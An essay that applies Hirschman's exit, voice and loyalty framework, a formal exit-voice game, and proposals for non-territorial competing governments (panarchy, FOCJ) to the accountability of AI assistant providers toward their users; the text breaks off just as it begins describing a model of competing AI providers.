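# Exit versus voice as accountability for AI systems that serve populations

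## Hirschman's framework and the question it raises about AI providers

Exit and voice are two ways people can respond when an organization they deal with gets worse. Exit means leaving, whether by buying from a rival, giving up a membership or emigrating. Voice means trying to change the organization from within, whether by complaining, protesting, voting or making a legal claim. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the pair in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, his 1970 book about decline in firms, organizations and states. Social scientists have since applied the framework to schools, trade unions, emigration and revolutions.

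Exit and voice also apply to a newer relationship, the one between AI providers and their users. A few companies (the providers) run AI assistants, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation, and hundreds of millions of people use them. Users don't elect a provider, and it doesn't need their consent to change how its assistant behaves. It might have the assistant refuse medical questions it used to answer, recommend the products of firms that pay for the favour, or drop a manner of speaking that people liked. Users who object can move to another assistant, complain, or put up with the change, but they can't vote the provider out as citizens can a government. Can the freedom to change provider make up for the lack of that vote?

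Many economists would say that exit can hold a provider accountable, and that it may even work better than voice. *Taking Voice Seriously*, by Leonard Schoppa, recounts Hirschman's disagreement with Milton Friedman on this point. Friedman wanted parents to have vouchers so they could express their view of a school by taking their children out of it, and he looked down on the "cumbrous political channels" they had to use otherwise. Hirschman replied that a person with less training in economics might naively think that the direct way to express a view is to express it. Hirschman's book is largely an attempt to work out when exit succeeds and when it makes things worse.

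### How exit can fail

Hirschman came to the subject through a puzzle in Nigeria. In the 1960s the state railways there performed badly despite competition from lorries, even for peanuts that had to travel hundreds of miles to the ports, which a railway should have been better placed to carry. Hirschman's explanation was that competition failed to force the railways to improve for two reasons. The railways could fall back on the public treasury, so losing freight did not frighten their managers. The shippers who switched to lorries were also the ones who would otherwise have made the most trouble, so pressure for a politically painful reform never built up. He thought the public might have fought for a better railway if there had been no lorries.

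So exit repairs an organization only under certain conditions. The managers must notice the departures, care about the lost revenue, and have enough time and money left to fix the problem. Hirschman concluded that a firm does best with a mixture of alert and inert customers. The alert ones leave early, which warns the firm that something is wrong. The inert ones keep paying while the firm looks for the fault, and without them it might go under before it could act.

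Exit can also fail when all the firms in a market get worse in the same way, because each loses customers to the others but gains theirs, and no firm's sales fall enough to alarm it. Customers put energy into searching for alternatives that they might otherwise have put into protesting. Schoppa gives the example of a market with three carmakers that all sell unsafe cars. The same would happen in the market for AI assistants if the leading providers all adopted the same unwelcome practice at about the same time.

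Even when a user's departure hurts the provider, it reveals little about why the user left. A fall in subscribers shows that something is wrong, while users who complain can explain what it is. This matters more for an assistant than for a railway because an assistant does so many things. The provider sees the same cancelled account whether a user left over the assistant's price, politics, mistakes or tone.

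Hirschman's best-known example is a state school in decline. The parents who care most about quality, and who would have known what to complain about, are the first to move their children to private schools. The school keeps its budget despite losing them. Hirschman called an organization that welcomes such departures a "lazy monopoly". A greedy monopolist wants to keep its customers so it can overcharge them, but a lazy one is glad to lose the demanding ones because the rest will leave it alone. It therefore benefits from a little competition, which gives the demanding customers somewhere to go. Hirschman saw the same pattern in Latin American rulers who let their opponents go into exile, where they could do less harm to the regime. The provider of an AI assistant could be in the same position if the users who notice a change first are also those who can most easily switch.

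Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, was his term for an attachment that keeps critics from leaving for a while even when they could do better elsewhere, and makes them more willing to speak up if they believe it could help. It does the most good where it looks least rational, in an organization with a close rival, because nothing else would keep the alert members there. But loyalty should not rule out leaving altogether, since a complaint has more force when the person making it might leave. Hirschman also put the boycott on the border between exit and voice, because boycotters leave but name a condition on which they will come back.

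Hirschman at first thought that easier exit meant less voice. He revised this view after the events of 1989 in East Germany, where large numbers of people left through Hungary and their departure led those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

People can stop using some services without escaping their effects. Economists call a good public if it reaches everyone whether or not they pay for it, like clean air or national defence, and harms can be public in the same sense. A parent who moves a child from a state school to a private one still lives among people the state school educated, well or badly. Hirschman thought this gives the parent a reason to stay and fight even when the private school is better, because leaving may make the state school worse, and the parent would still live with the results. Likewise, someone who cancels an AI assistant may still apply for a job at a company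 that uses it to sort applications.

In *Spillovers from Voice and Exit*, Adam Martin examines these side effects on other people and is more favourable to exit. He compares voice to a positional good, one whose value depends on having more of it than others do. The more influence one person's voice has over a common decision, the less everyone else's has, and a few people may end up with nearly all the influence. Exit is more like a telephone, which is worth more to its owner when other people have one too. Hirschman's mixture of alert and inert customers fits this picture, because the inert ones benefit when the firm fixes a problem, even though they did nothing to bring that about, but the school does not fit, because the pupils who remain are worse off. Whether an AI provider is more like the firm or the school depends on whether it minds losing the people who leave.

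### What would make a provider accountable

A bakery that changes its recipe because customers are leaving has responded to them, but nobody has held it accountable. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) takes a definition of accountability from the literature on public administration, under which an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can demand information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, judge it and impose a sanction. Kun insists that without a sanction there is no accountability, however much the agent explains. The purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct, so his own diagram of the process ends with a change to the AI system.

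His historical example is clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. The barons were to elect twenty-five of their number. Any four could bring a grievance to the king or his chief justice and claim redress, and the twenty-five had the right to enforce the charter with all their might. In this example, the king was the agent, the twenty-five were the forum, and war was the sanction.

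It was accountability, but hardly democratic. The king's decisions also bound peasants and townspeople, who had no part in choosing the twenty-five. Democratic accountability requires two conditions that were missing. First, people must hold the decision-maker to account as equals, so that nobody's objection counts for more because of land or money. Second, the forum must include, or answer to, everyone bound by the decisions. Democratic accountability is therefore the power of people subject to decisions, as equals, to demand reasons from those who decide and to sanction or remove them. Kun's aim that all AI should be accountable to the people it affects includes the second condition but does not specify the first.

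Customers can sanction a provider by leaving, sometimes severely. But their leaving does not oblige the provider to explain or discuss anything, and the sanction grows with the size of the customer's bill, so a company that cancels ten thousand accounts hurts the provider more than a student who cancels one. People whom the system affects but who never had an account cannot impose this sanction at all.

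Kun judges that neither market pressure nor the law is yet strong enough to hold AI products reliably to account. He grants that market pressure works for some other products. Makers of wireless equipment submit to compatibility tests because nobody would buy a hotspot that connects to some devices and not to others. Buyers would notice that defect on the first day, and they all want the same thing. Users have no similar way to detect that an AI assistant is tilting its advice slightly towards an advertiser.

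Voice should be judged by the same standard, and much of it falls short. A provider may ignore voice that comes through a feedback button, a petition or an angry forum thread. Effective voice binds the decision-maker under a known procedure, as a court ruling or an election does. Martin's worry that educated and well-organized people tend to accumulate scarce influence also applies here. Equal votes are a way to prevent this, because they give each person the same share of influence.

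### A game of leaving, speaking and staying silent

Hirschman presented his framework in prose, and critics complained for decades that it could explain almost any outcome. One answer is a small formal model by the political scientists Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. They wrote it for a citizen and a government, but it can also be applied to a user and a provider.

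Before the game begins, the government has taken a benefit worth 1 from the citizen, for example by raising a tax or withdrawing a right. The citizen can leave, which is worth E to her, do nothing, which is worth 0, or speak up in the hope of getting the benefit back, which lowers her payoff by c. If she speaks up, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. The government gains L from any citizen who stays, through taxes, political support or future investment. Both L and c are greater than 0.

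| How the game ends | Citizen receives | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| She speaks and gets the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| She speaks, the government ignores her, she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She speaks, the government ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Clark and colleagues call the silent option "loyalty". The word is a little misleading, since their silent citizen stays because she has no better option and feels none of the attachment Hirschman had in mind.

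Solving such a game starts from the last move. A citizen whom the government has ignored has already lost c whether she stays or leaves, so she leaves if E is above 0. Clark and colleagues call this a credible exit threat. The government can predict her choice. If she will stay, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her. If she will leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only when L is above 1. The government depends on the citizen if L is above 1 and is autonomous from her otherwise. At the first move, the citizen speaks only if she expects to succeed and if success, worth 1 − c, is at least as good to her as leaving.

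If speaking reduces the citizen's payoff by 0.2, a successful complaint is worth 0.8. The next table shows the citizen's payoff from each opening move for four pairs of values.

| E | L | Leave at once | Stay silent | Speak | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 (government gives way) | Speaks, and succeeds |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 (government ignores her, she stays) | Stays silent |
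| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 (government ignores her, she leaves) | Leaves at once |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 (government gives way) | Leaves at once |

In the top row, the citizen is willing to leave, and the government values her loyalty (1.5) more than the benefit it took from her (1), so it returns the benefit. Lowering her exit payoff from 0.5 to −0.5 is enough to silence her, even though the government values her loyalty as much as before. The government then keeps the benefit and her loyalty, for a total of 2.5. Raising L, the value it places on her loyalty, would not help her, because a government that is sure of keeping her has no reason to return the benefit.

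Where L is only 0.5, the citizen is able to leave, but this wins her nothing from the government, which prefers to keep what it took. Speaking up would only lower her payoff, so she leaves without doing so. In the last row, the government would have given way if she had spoken up, and would have been better off (1.5 against 1), but she leaves because that is slightly better for her than winning the argument. Clark and colleagues connect this result to Hirschman's example of wealthy parents who could have forced a public school to reform but send their children to private schools instead.

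Exit is usually a matter of degree for the user of an assistant, and the game can represent this with a switching cost. Suppose a rival assistant offers what the user has lost, worth 1, and switching to it costs s in money, time and lost data. Then E = 1 − s. The user has a credible exit threat if s is below 1, and prefers speaking to leaving if s is at least c. If the provider depends on the user, the user leaves without complaining when the switching cost is below 0.2, complains and wins when it is from 0.2 up to 1, and puts up with the change when it is 1 or more. The rows with L = 1.5 correspond to switching costs of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.1.

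Voice works best when leaving is somewhat inconvenient, which is close to Hirschman's own view. The benefit was set at 1 only for convenience, so the result depends on the switching cost relative to the harm. Even a provider that depends heavily on its users can take anything from them that is worth less to them than the trouble of switching, so small changes for the worse are safer for the provider than large ones.

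The game also shows that an outsider can learn little by watching. The two users who leave at once look alike, though only one had a provider that would have listened. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because people may be content or may see no point in speaking. In the second case, an observer cannot tell from their silence how far the provider depends on them. Clark and colleagues point again to East Germany. For most of the period after the war its citizens were quiet, and observers thought the regime was stable and fairly independent of them. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, East Germans gained a credible exit and began to protest, and the regime turned out to have needed them. By the same logic, a high renewal rate among an assistant's subscribers does not show that they approve of how it behaves.

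Clark and colleagues then add an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit. If it leaves the benefit alone, it receives L. Suppose that the government depends on the citizen and that she could credibly leave. Taking the benefit then leads either to her departure, which gives the government 1, or to a protest that harms the government and after which it must give the benefit back. Both outcomes are worth less to the government than L, so it never takes the benefit. The people with the most influence therefore never have to speak. Clark and colleagues cite the Wallenberg family, which reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto was "To be, not to be seen". A count of complaints to an AI provider would similarly miss its most influential customers, perhaps a few large businesses whose wishes it considers before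 it changes anything.

The versions so far are unrealistic because nobody in them complains in vain. Complaints can fail if the citizen does not know whether the government depends on her. She may then speak because she believes it does, discover that it does not, and leave.

How far this supports the view that exit is the true source of accountability depends on what counts as exit. Clark and colleagues argue that voice is powerless without a credible exit, and that Hirschman had the order backwards when he made the decision to leave depend on the prospects of voice. But they count any withdrawal of support as exit, including a vote against the incumbent. A voter who never leaves her country but helps to vote out its government has used exit in their sense and voice in Hirschman's. Their game shows that a decision-maker can ignore a complaint with no sanction behind it, and in a democracy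 that sanction can be a vote. The users of an AI assistant have no vote over its provider. Apart from the law and bad publicity, their only sanction is to leave, so the game may describe AI providers better than it describes elected governments.

L is also specific to each pair of provider and user. A provider can depend on its business customers and be autonomous from people who use the free version, some of whom may cost more to serve than they bring in. A change to an assistant usually reaches many users at once, so the provider considers how many will leave and rarely weighs one person's departure against one person's loss.

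### When people cannot leave

Schoppa objects to Clark and colleagues' assumption that the citizens who face the government have already organized or had no need to. Schoppa thinks this leaves out the central part of politics. Organizing is hard because each person would rather let the others do the work. If enough people join, the effort succeeds with little sacrifice from each, but if too few join, they suffer for a failed effort. The group can settle into either general silence or mass protest, depending on what each member expects the others to do.

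Schoppa argues that people are more likely to protest when exit is difficult. He borrows a story from the political scientist Luis Medina about a dictator who wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. People need water and cannot find a cheaper supply by moving nearby, so the increase affects all of them at once, and each has reason to expect the others to be just as angry. Schoppa's other mechanism works slowly. Protest spreads through people who know one another, and they form these ties in neighbourhoods, workplaces and clubs that members do not leave lightly. The ties weaken where people come and go freely.

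That explains why people might speak, but not why anyone in power would listen. Schoppa concedes to Clark and colleagues that if the two sides are dividing a fixed pie and know everything about each other, even an organized group needs to threaten to withdraw its support to be heard. But real rulers know less, and they share some interests with the people they rule. The dictator can double the price of water, then triple it, and stop at the first signs of organized anger, long before a revolt. Schoppa cites work by Ahmed and Stasavage on early agricultural societies, whose rulers were more likely to set up councils where they found it hard to judge how much the land yielded. They wanted to tax their peasants without ruining them, so they needed someone to tell them how the peasants were faring.

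Schoppa draws the argument as two curves, showing how much reform exit and voice each bring about. The exit curve is high only where leaving is almost effortless, and the voice curve climbs steeply as leaving becomes nearly impossible. The wide trough between them covers cases where people can leave easily enough that they never organize, but not easily enough to create much pressure for reform. Schoppa expects that a market with a few large suppliers will usually sit in this trough. If he is right, giving people a little more choice can leave them with less influence than they had with no choice.

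The curves illustrate a theory and are not based on data; Schoppa ends by calling for experiments and observational studies over the whole range of exit costs. The position of the trough is also open to dispute. In the calculation above, a user with a middling switching cost complains and wins, provided that the provider depends on that user and the loss is larger than the cost of moving. Schoppa would answer that no large supplier depends on one customer. He makes this argument in reply to the political theorist Mark Warren, who wants governments to give everyone, not only the rich, the means to choose among providers of public services. Schoppa agrees that choice without such help serves only those with money, but he argues that a health insurer loses and learns nothing when a subscriber leaves and another joins the next day.

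An AI assistant seems to have several features of the trough. There are a few big providers, and users can switch between them, but with some difficulty (a later section sets out some evidence for this). The slow mechanism also looks weak, because people mostly use an assistant alone and have no reason to know its other users. But a sudden change that reaches everybody on the same day is much like the price of water in Medina's story, at least for users who feel they have no substitute.

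Some evidence from an ordinary market partly supports Schoppa. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) treats voice as part of a relational contract, an unwritten understanding that both parties keep because they expect to go on dealing with each other. The customer complains instead of leaving, and the firm responds. The paper's model predicts more voice in concentrated markets, where a few firms carry most of the trade. The paper tests this prediction on tweets to the major US airlines. People tweeted at an airline more when its flights ran late, and the increase was especially large where the airline operated a large share of the flights in a market. The airlines were also more likely to answer customers from those markets.

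If good exit options were all that mattered, the passengers with the fewest alternatives should have received the fewest replies. Clark and colleagues could still explain the result. An airline that dominates a city will sell many more tickets to the people who live there, so it may value each of them more highly, and a higher L can offset the difficulty of leaving as long as passengers could still leave. The finding is also modest, because a reply to a tweet does not make flights punctual or give the passenger any power to demand reasons or change the schedule. Nor does tweeting need the collective effort that Schoppa has in mind, since one person can do it in a minute. Gans and colleagues do show that customers may still complain, and firms may still answer them, when competition is weak.

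### Four questions to put to every case

Theory does not settle the matter. The answer depends on facts that vary by case, and four questions identify them.

1. Who can leave? A right to leave that exists on paper counts for little. The test is whether the person would in fact go if the provider ignored them, which requires a rival that offers what they need. Reformers who want governments that people can join and leave one by one (Frey and Eichenberger's "functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions" are the best-known design) hope to extend this freedom to nearly everyone. With a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy, nobody would have it.

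2. What does leaving cost? Money is often the smallest part. A user may also lose stored conversations, working habits, connections to other software, or an attachment to one particular system. These costs fall unevenly, so the same change can set one person free to threaten and leave another with no choice but to accept it.

3. What does leaving tell the provider? A departure can be silent, or it can come with a reason and a condition for return. It also has to reach someone who minds. A provider that is growing fast may lose every one of its critics and see nothing in its totals.

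4. Whom do the provider's decisions bind who is not a customer? The applicant whom an employer screens with an AI system never chose the system and has no account to cancel. For such people exit from the provider is no remedy, however cheap it is for everyone else, and any power they have over the provider must come through a law, a court, a public body or some other form of voice.

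## Proposals for governments that compete without territory

The most ambitious case for exit applies it to government itself. A citizen who dislikes the elected government must obey it or emigrate. Emigrating can mean giving up a job, a home and a language, so for most people it is not a real option. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, a few writers have argued that leaving is this hard because each state rules everyone in a territory. If governments instead enrolled people one by one, as churches and insurers do, two neighbours could live under different governments, and either could switch without moving.

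These proposals go further than any market in letting people choose who rules them. They also show what else their designers thought was needed for exit to hold a ruler to account.

### De Puydt's register of governments

*Panarchy*, an article published by the Belgian botanist Paul-Émile de Puydt in July 1860, describes how such a system might run day to day. Each community would open a Bureau of Political Membership, which would send every adult a form, like those for income tax or dog registration, asking what government they wanted. Someone who answered "monarchy" would also have to say whether it should be absolute or moderate. Once a clerk had registered the answer, the person would obey that government's laws, pay its taxes, and have no more to do with a neighbour's government than a Prussian had with the Belgian authorities.

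Leaving would take another visit to the Bureau and a very small fee. De Puydt saw that no government could plan a budget if its subjects came and went at will, so he proposed a minimum term of, say, one year. People who liked none of the governments on offer could found one by handing in its statutes and a list for members to sign, and paying a larger fee. If they were too few to cover its costs, they would have to join an existing government until they had recruited more.

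He gave less attention to disputes between subjects of different governments. He thought the rules that peaceful neighbouring states already followed would cover most of them, and ordinary courts would handle the rest. For interests common to everyone in a district, each government would have roughly the same relationship to the whole nation as a Swiss canton or an American state has to its federal government.

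De Puydt modeled his proposal on religious toleration. Europeans had once killed one another over which church should rule, but by 1860 rival churches shared the same towns under the same laws. He expected politics to become just as peaceful, because a dissatisfied subject who could change governments would have no reason to revolt. He also expected governments to improve, since each would have to match whatever its competitors did well.

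Voice is optional in de Puydt's scheme. He wrote that freedom "should extend to the right not to be free", so a person could register under an absolute monarch and have no say in the monarch's decisions. That person's only protection would be the right to leave at the end of the term. The monarch would learn little from departures, because the register would show how many subjects had left but not why.

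De Puydt also claimed that a change of government affects only the person who makes it, and compared it to the divorce of a childless couple. That is hard to believe if the government has taken out a thirty-year loan to build a railway. Subjects who leave after one year have had some use of the railway, and those who remain owe the whole debt.

The idea won few followers. De Bellis (2023), in *Panarchy*, an anthology on the subject, traces it to the economist Gustave de Molinari, who proposed in 1849 that competing agencies should sell people protection. Fellow liberals at the Political Economy Society in Paris rejected this within the year as unworkable, if not absurd. De Puydt's article was forgotten until 1909, when Max Nettlau, a historian of anarchism, came across it. Hillis, in *Functional local & network sovereignties*, observes that most recent plans for online communities with powers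 of their own still rest on territory and recognition by existing states. For example, the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's "network state" is a community whose supporters pool money to buy land in various countries and which in time wins acceptance as a state.

### Tucker's defence and the problem of natural monopoly

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker gave panarchy a modern defence in *The Best States*. He treats states as sellers and people as buyers, with explicit contracts between them. One state might offer generous health care and schooling at a high price, while another might offer very little at a low price. This competition works only if people can switch states easily, and territorial states make switching hard because people have to move. Tucker draws on Hirschman and the economist Douglass North to argue that easy exit would prevent political monopolies and make states more efficient.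 His states could still coerce their clients, which distinguishes them from protection agencies, but their right to do so would come from a contract rather than from control of territory.

Hirschman only partly supports this argument. A state funded only by its members' payments could not fall back on a treasury the way the Nigerian railways did, but the members best able to judge it would still be the most likely to leave.

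Tucker himself raises a different worry, that the state may be a natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is a service that one supplier can provide more cheaply than several, such as piped water, and protection could be another example. When two enforcers back opposite sides in a dispute, the stronger one is likely to get its way. Clients then have a reason to join the stronger enforcer, which makes it stronger still, until the others have no clients left. In that case, competition between governments would end with a single government, and people would no longer be able to switch easily to another.

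Tucker rejects this conclusion. He argues that the territorial state is not a natural monopoly, that a market in non-territorial states needs no coercive "super-state" to regulate it, and that recent technology has made such states cheaper to run. He accepts that some ethical objections to panarchy are valid but holds that the arguments for it outweigh them on utilitarian grounds.

His second claim is the hardest to accept, and de Puydt's own scheme counts against it because it relied on common courts and something like a federal government. Other supporters of competition have also made concessions on this point. Stringham, in *Overlapping Jurisdictions, Proprietary Communities, and Competition in the Realm of Law*, reports that classical liberals think competing law enforcers cannot work in the same place. His alternative has one enforcer in each region, a landowner who polices the property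 for profit and has to please the people who use it. These enforcers still compete, but a resident who is unhappy with the policing still has to move house.

A milder form of panarchy avoids most of this trouble. In a review for the Independent Institute of an earlier anthology edited by Tucker and de Bellis, Vlad Tarko separates the extreme view that all governments should be non-territorial from the moderate view that many of their services could be. Taxes could still pay for those services, for instance through vouchers. In Tarko's example, the Romanian education ministry could open schools in Spain, under its own rules, for Romanians who move there, and Spain would not have to provide Romanian-language schools. The police and the courts could stay as they are.

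### Functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions

The economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger developed the moderate view into a constitutional design called functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions (FOCJ). In *A Utopia?*, Frey (2001) argued that function rather than territory could be the main characteristic of a government. In *A New Concept of European Federalism*, Frey (2009) then set out the design for the European Union, with each letter of the acronym standing for a requirement.

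The F stands for "functional". Each jurisdiction performs one or a few tasks and covers the area those tasks serve, so that the people who benefit are, as nearly as possible, the people who pay. The best size for a school system differs from the best size for a power plant or an army. Frey expects most jurisdictions to be small, though one for defence might cover all of Europe.

The O stands for overlapping, which means that a person belongs to several jurisdictions at once, perhaps one for schools, one for hospitals and one for waste collection. Two jurisdictions that offer the same service may also operate in the same area, and each one's territory can be scattered.

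The C stands for "competing," which for Frey covers voting as well as leaving. Members can leave the jurisdiction entirely or for only some of its functions. They also elect its managers directly and can call referendums on particular issues.

J means that these bodies are governments that can enforce their decisions and levy taxes. The power to tax matters to Frey because local politicians who depend on grants from central government learn to please it and have little reason to spend the money carefully. Politicians who must raise the money from their own voters have to show that a service is worth its cost.

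Who may leave depends on the kind of membership. In one kind, a commune (the smallest unit of local government) joins as a whole, and its citizens automatically become members. The commune can vote to leave, but an individual resident can leave only by moving away. In the other kind, individuals choose their own jurisdiction, although the law may require them to belong to one for a given function, as many countries require people to have health insurance but let them pick the insurer.

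The votes are essential to the design. Frey writes that "the exit option does not suffice to induce governments to act efficiently". In response to the complaint that citizens would face too many elections, he proposes three or four voting days a year, with ballots by post or email. Other defenders of exit also support voting. Somin (2014), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, And Political Freedom*, argues that "foot voting", choosing a government by moving to it, can partly offset the weaknesses of the ballot box, and he calls the right to vote an important part of political freedom.

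### A school jurisdiction that loses a commune

An invented example shows how the two mechanisms would work together. Four communes, each with 2,500 taxpayers and 500 pupils, run their schools through one jurisdiction. Teaching costs 9,000 francs per pupil. Buildings, loans and administration cost another 6 million francs, regardless of enrolment. The budget is therefore 24 million francs, or 2,400 francs per taxpayer.

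The managers decide to close the village school in one of the communes, Oberdorf. Its residents can call a referendum in the whole jurisdiction and vote against the managers at the next election. If the other three communes outvote them both times, Oberdorf can hold its own vote and leave.

Oberdorf's departure would save the jurisdiction 4.5 million francs in teaching costs but lose it 6 million in taxes. The remaining 7,500 taxpayers would have to cover 19.5 million, or 2,600 francs each, which is 200 more than before. Managers who can foresee this should be willing to spend up to the net loss of 1.5 million francs a year to keep the village school open. In the terms of Clark, Golder and Golder's game, Oberdorf has a credible exit and the jurisdiction depends on it, so the managers have some reason to heed its complaints even though it is in a minority. They would also know what the complaint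 was, because the residents would have argued about it in public for months, whereas De Puydt's monarch would have seen only that some names had moved to another list.

Oberdorf residents who voted to stay would have to leave the jurisdiction with everyone else, and could return only by moving to another commune. Frey wants as few restraints on exit as possible, but he does not require free entry. A neighbouring jurisdiction may charge Oberdorf to join, and its members vote on whether the price is high enough. If they vote no, Oberdorf has to run its own schools, perhaps at a higher cost than before.

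### How far the precedents go

Frey offers Switzerland and the United States as evidence that the design is practical, but admits that their single-purpose bodies do not always meet all his requirements. When he wrote, Switzerland had 2,940 political communes and roughly 5,000 special communes that overlapped with them. The most important special communes ran schools, and their citizens set the tax rate at a meeting. Thousands of associations of communes ran hospitals, sewers and refuse collection, but these had no power to tax and rarely let citizens take part directly. In the United States, "special districts" do similar work. Frey cites a 1984 study by Stephen Mehay which found that the autonomous and democratic districts were significantly more efficient than the rest. Existing municipalities try to stop new districts from forming, and some states help them by requiring a minimum population.

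Friedrich, in *Legal European Company Forms to Realize Cross Border FOCJ*, also counts school jurisdictions in both countries as examples of the type. He then asks whether European law has a suitable legal form for jurisdictions that cross a border.

These bodies are good evidence that a government can do one job, tax for it and answer to its own voters, but weaker evidence about exit. The Swiss school communes serve the children of particular political communes, so a family that wants a different one would ordinarily have to move. Church communes come closest to individual exit, since a Swiss citizen may choose which one to belong to and pays its tax while a member. But the church, on which De Puydt also built his whole theory, is an unusually easy case, because a Protestant loses nothing when a neighbour becomes a Catholic.

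### Why a democratic people might need a state

In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Sarah Song (2012) gives reasons to keep democracy inside territorial states. The boundary problem is the question of who belongs to a self-governing people. A vote cannot settle it, because someone must first decide who may vote. Many theorists answer that everyone affected by a decision, or everyone coerced by it, should have a say in it. Song objects that these answers would require either a worldwide electorate or a new electorate for every decision.

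Her argument starts from political equality, which she regards as part of democracy itself. People are political equals only if they have the same rights and a real opportunity to use them, which requires limits on inequality in money and knowledge. Solidarity helps bring about this equality, because citizens who care about one another will listen to opponents and pay taxes that help people poorer than themselves.

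Song thinks the modern state serves these ends better than the alternatives, for three reasons. It defines rights, judges disputes about them and has the power to enforce them. It is also the main place where people have learned to trust one another enough to take part in common decisions. And its representatives know in advance whom they must answer to, which they could not know if the electorate kept changing.

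Her objection about changing electorates does little to weaken the case for FOCJ, since a school jurisdiction has a list of members that lasts from one vote to the next. Some of her evidence even favours small jurisdictions. She cites studies that found the highest turnout in very small countries such as Malta, perhaps because voters there are more likely to think their vote could decide the result. Her points about rights and solidarity are harder for defenders of FOCJ to answer.

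Frey largely agrees with her on enforcement. He would keep nation states for whatever they do well, and he wants a constitution that lets citizens appeal to a constitutional court if other governments block a new jurisdiction. The right to compete would therefore be protected by a power above the competitors. Panarchy has more difficulty here, because if a man under one government injures a neighbour under another, somebody has to decide whose law applies and make the loser comply. De Puydt leaves this to the ordinary courts without explaining who would appoint the judges or enforce their rulings.

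Redistribution is a more serious problem for FOCJ. Suppose the school tax is proportional to income, and people in Oberdorf earn 120,000 francs on average while people in the other three communes earn 60,000. Suppose also that running its own schools would cost Oberdorf 3 million francs a year in buildings and administration, twice its equal share of those costs in the joint system.

| | Average tax in Oberdorf | Average tax in the other communes |
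|---|---|---|
| All four communes together | 3,840 francs | 1,920 francs |
| Oberdorf on its own | 3,000 francs | 2,600 francs |

Oberdorf's taxpayers save 840 francs each by leaving the joint schools, even though the total cost of schooling for the four communes has risen from 24 million francs to 27 million. They left to stop paying for other people's children, so their departure does not show that anything was wrong with the schools.

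Frey replies that people who can choose a service without moving have less reason to cluster in rich suburbs, so FOCJ should produce less segregation than ordinary federalism does. He expects redistribution based on solidarity, or serving as insurance, to survive because people want it. Where everyone wants the poor helped but would rather others paid, he would give the task to a higher level of government or to a special redistribution jurisdiction at national or European level. He also cites research suggesting that substantial redistribution is feasible in federal systems.

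That research covers American states, Switzerland and Flemish municipalities, where a rich taxpayer usually has to move house to escape a tax. FOCJ would make escape easier, so the findings may not apply to them. Song argues that self-interest can sustain insurance against bad luck, but not programmes for the worse off such as food stamps and housing subsidies. A redistribution jurisdiction would therefore have to forbid its rich members to leave, and a body that taxes everyone and lets nobody leave is very much like a state.

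For the price of entry, Frey borrows from the economic theory of clubs, in which a club admits only people who will pay the extra cost they impose on it. A disabled child may cost a school several times as much as other children. Members voting on her family's price could, without breaking the rules, set it higher than the family can afford.

The last test is how these proposals handle spillovers, the effects of a service on people outside the jurisdiction. Frey argues that jurisdictions form to keep spillovers small, and that people will found a new one wherever a large spillover remains. This is plausible when both sides gain, but less so when a town on a river saves money by treating its sewage badly. The towns downstream would welcome a common jurisdiction, but the upstream town has no reason to join unless they pay it or someone compels it.

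Song admits that territorial states have the same problem with foreigners, and she lists partial remedies. States can limit themselves by treaty. They can give one another's representatives seats in parliament, with a right to speak and perhaps to vote on some matters. They can also convene randomly chosen citizens from both sides of a border to deliberate. The towns on the river could adopt any of these remedies, but all of them are forms of voice. Exit can't help people downstream because they were never members of the upstream jurisdiction.

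### What carries over to AI providers

Of the features of these proposals, easy joining and leaving applies most readily to AI providers. A person can open an account with a second assistant without moving house or waiting for a year to end, and can keep the first. Using several assistants at once resembles belonging to overlapping jurisdictions. At least for a new user, the market for assistants is already closer to de Puydt's Bureau than any system of government is.

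The taxpayers of Oberdorf could call a referendum and oppose the managers before they considered leaving, and those who stayed kept both powers. Subscribers to an AI provider have neither power. Frey thought exit was insufficient even for a body that only runs schools, where people's reasons for leaving are fairly clear. An ordinary AI provider resembles one of de Puydt's absolute monarchies, which people join by choice and can influence only by leaving.

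Frey wanted a constitutional court because he expected politicians in power to obstruct new competitors, as American municipalities do. A large AI provider has a similar motive to keep rivals away from its users, and a market does not supply a court with authority over the competitors. The courts and regulators that could stop the provider belong to territorial states, so the freedom to leave it depends partly on the territorial state, which Song defends and panarchists would replace.

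Neither FOCJ nor companies in a market have to accept everyone. De Puydt's clerk would have added anyone's name to whichever list they chose, and a state ordinarily cannot turn away its own citizens. FOCJ, however, may refuse an applicant who will not pay enough, and a company may decline a customer or close an account. In compulsory health insurance, which Frey uses as a comparison, a sick person gains little from being free to choose any insurer unless insurers have to accept her. Likewise, someone whom no rival provider will accept cannot credibly threaten to leave her current one.

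## Whether competition between AI providers serves users: a theorem and an experiment

There is a mathematical argument that exit can be enough for users of AI, without the votes that Frey also wanted. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can do almost as well as she would with a perfectly loyal assistant, even when every provider's aims conflict with hers. The proof assumes that the providers' aims differ from hers in different directions and that she can tell which assistant serves her best.

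### The user, the providers and the game

In the model, a user has to make a decision without knowing some fact that determines which choice is best. Her utility is a number that measures how well the decision turns out for her. Each provider's utility also depends on what she decides. For example, a drug company that sponsors a medical assistant may want patients to recover but also want doctors to prescribe its drugs.

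The game has four steps.

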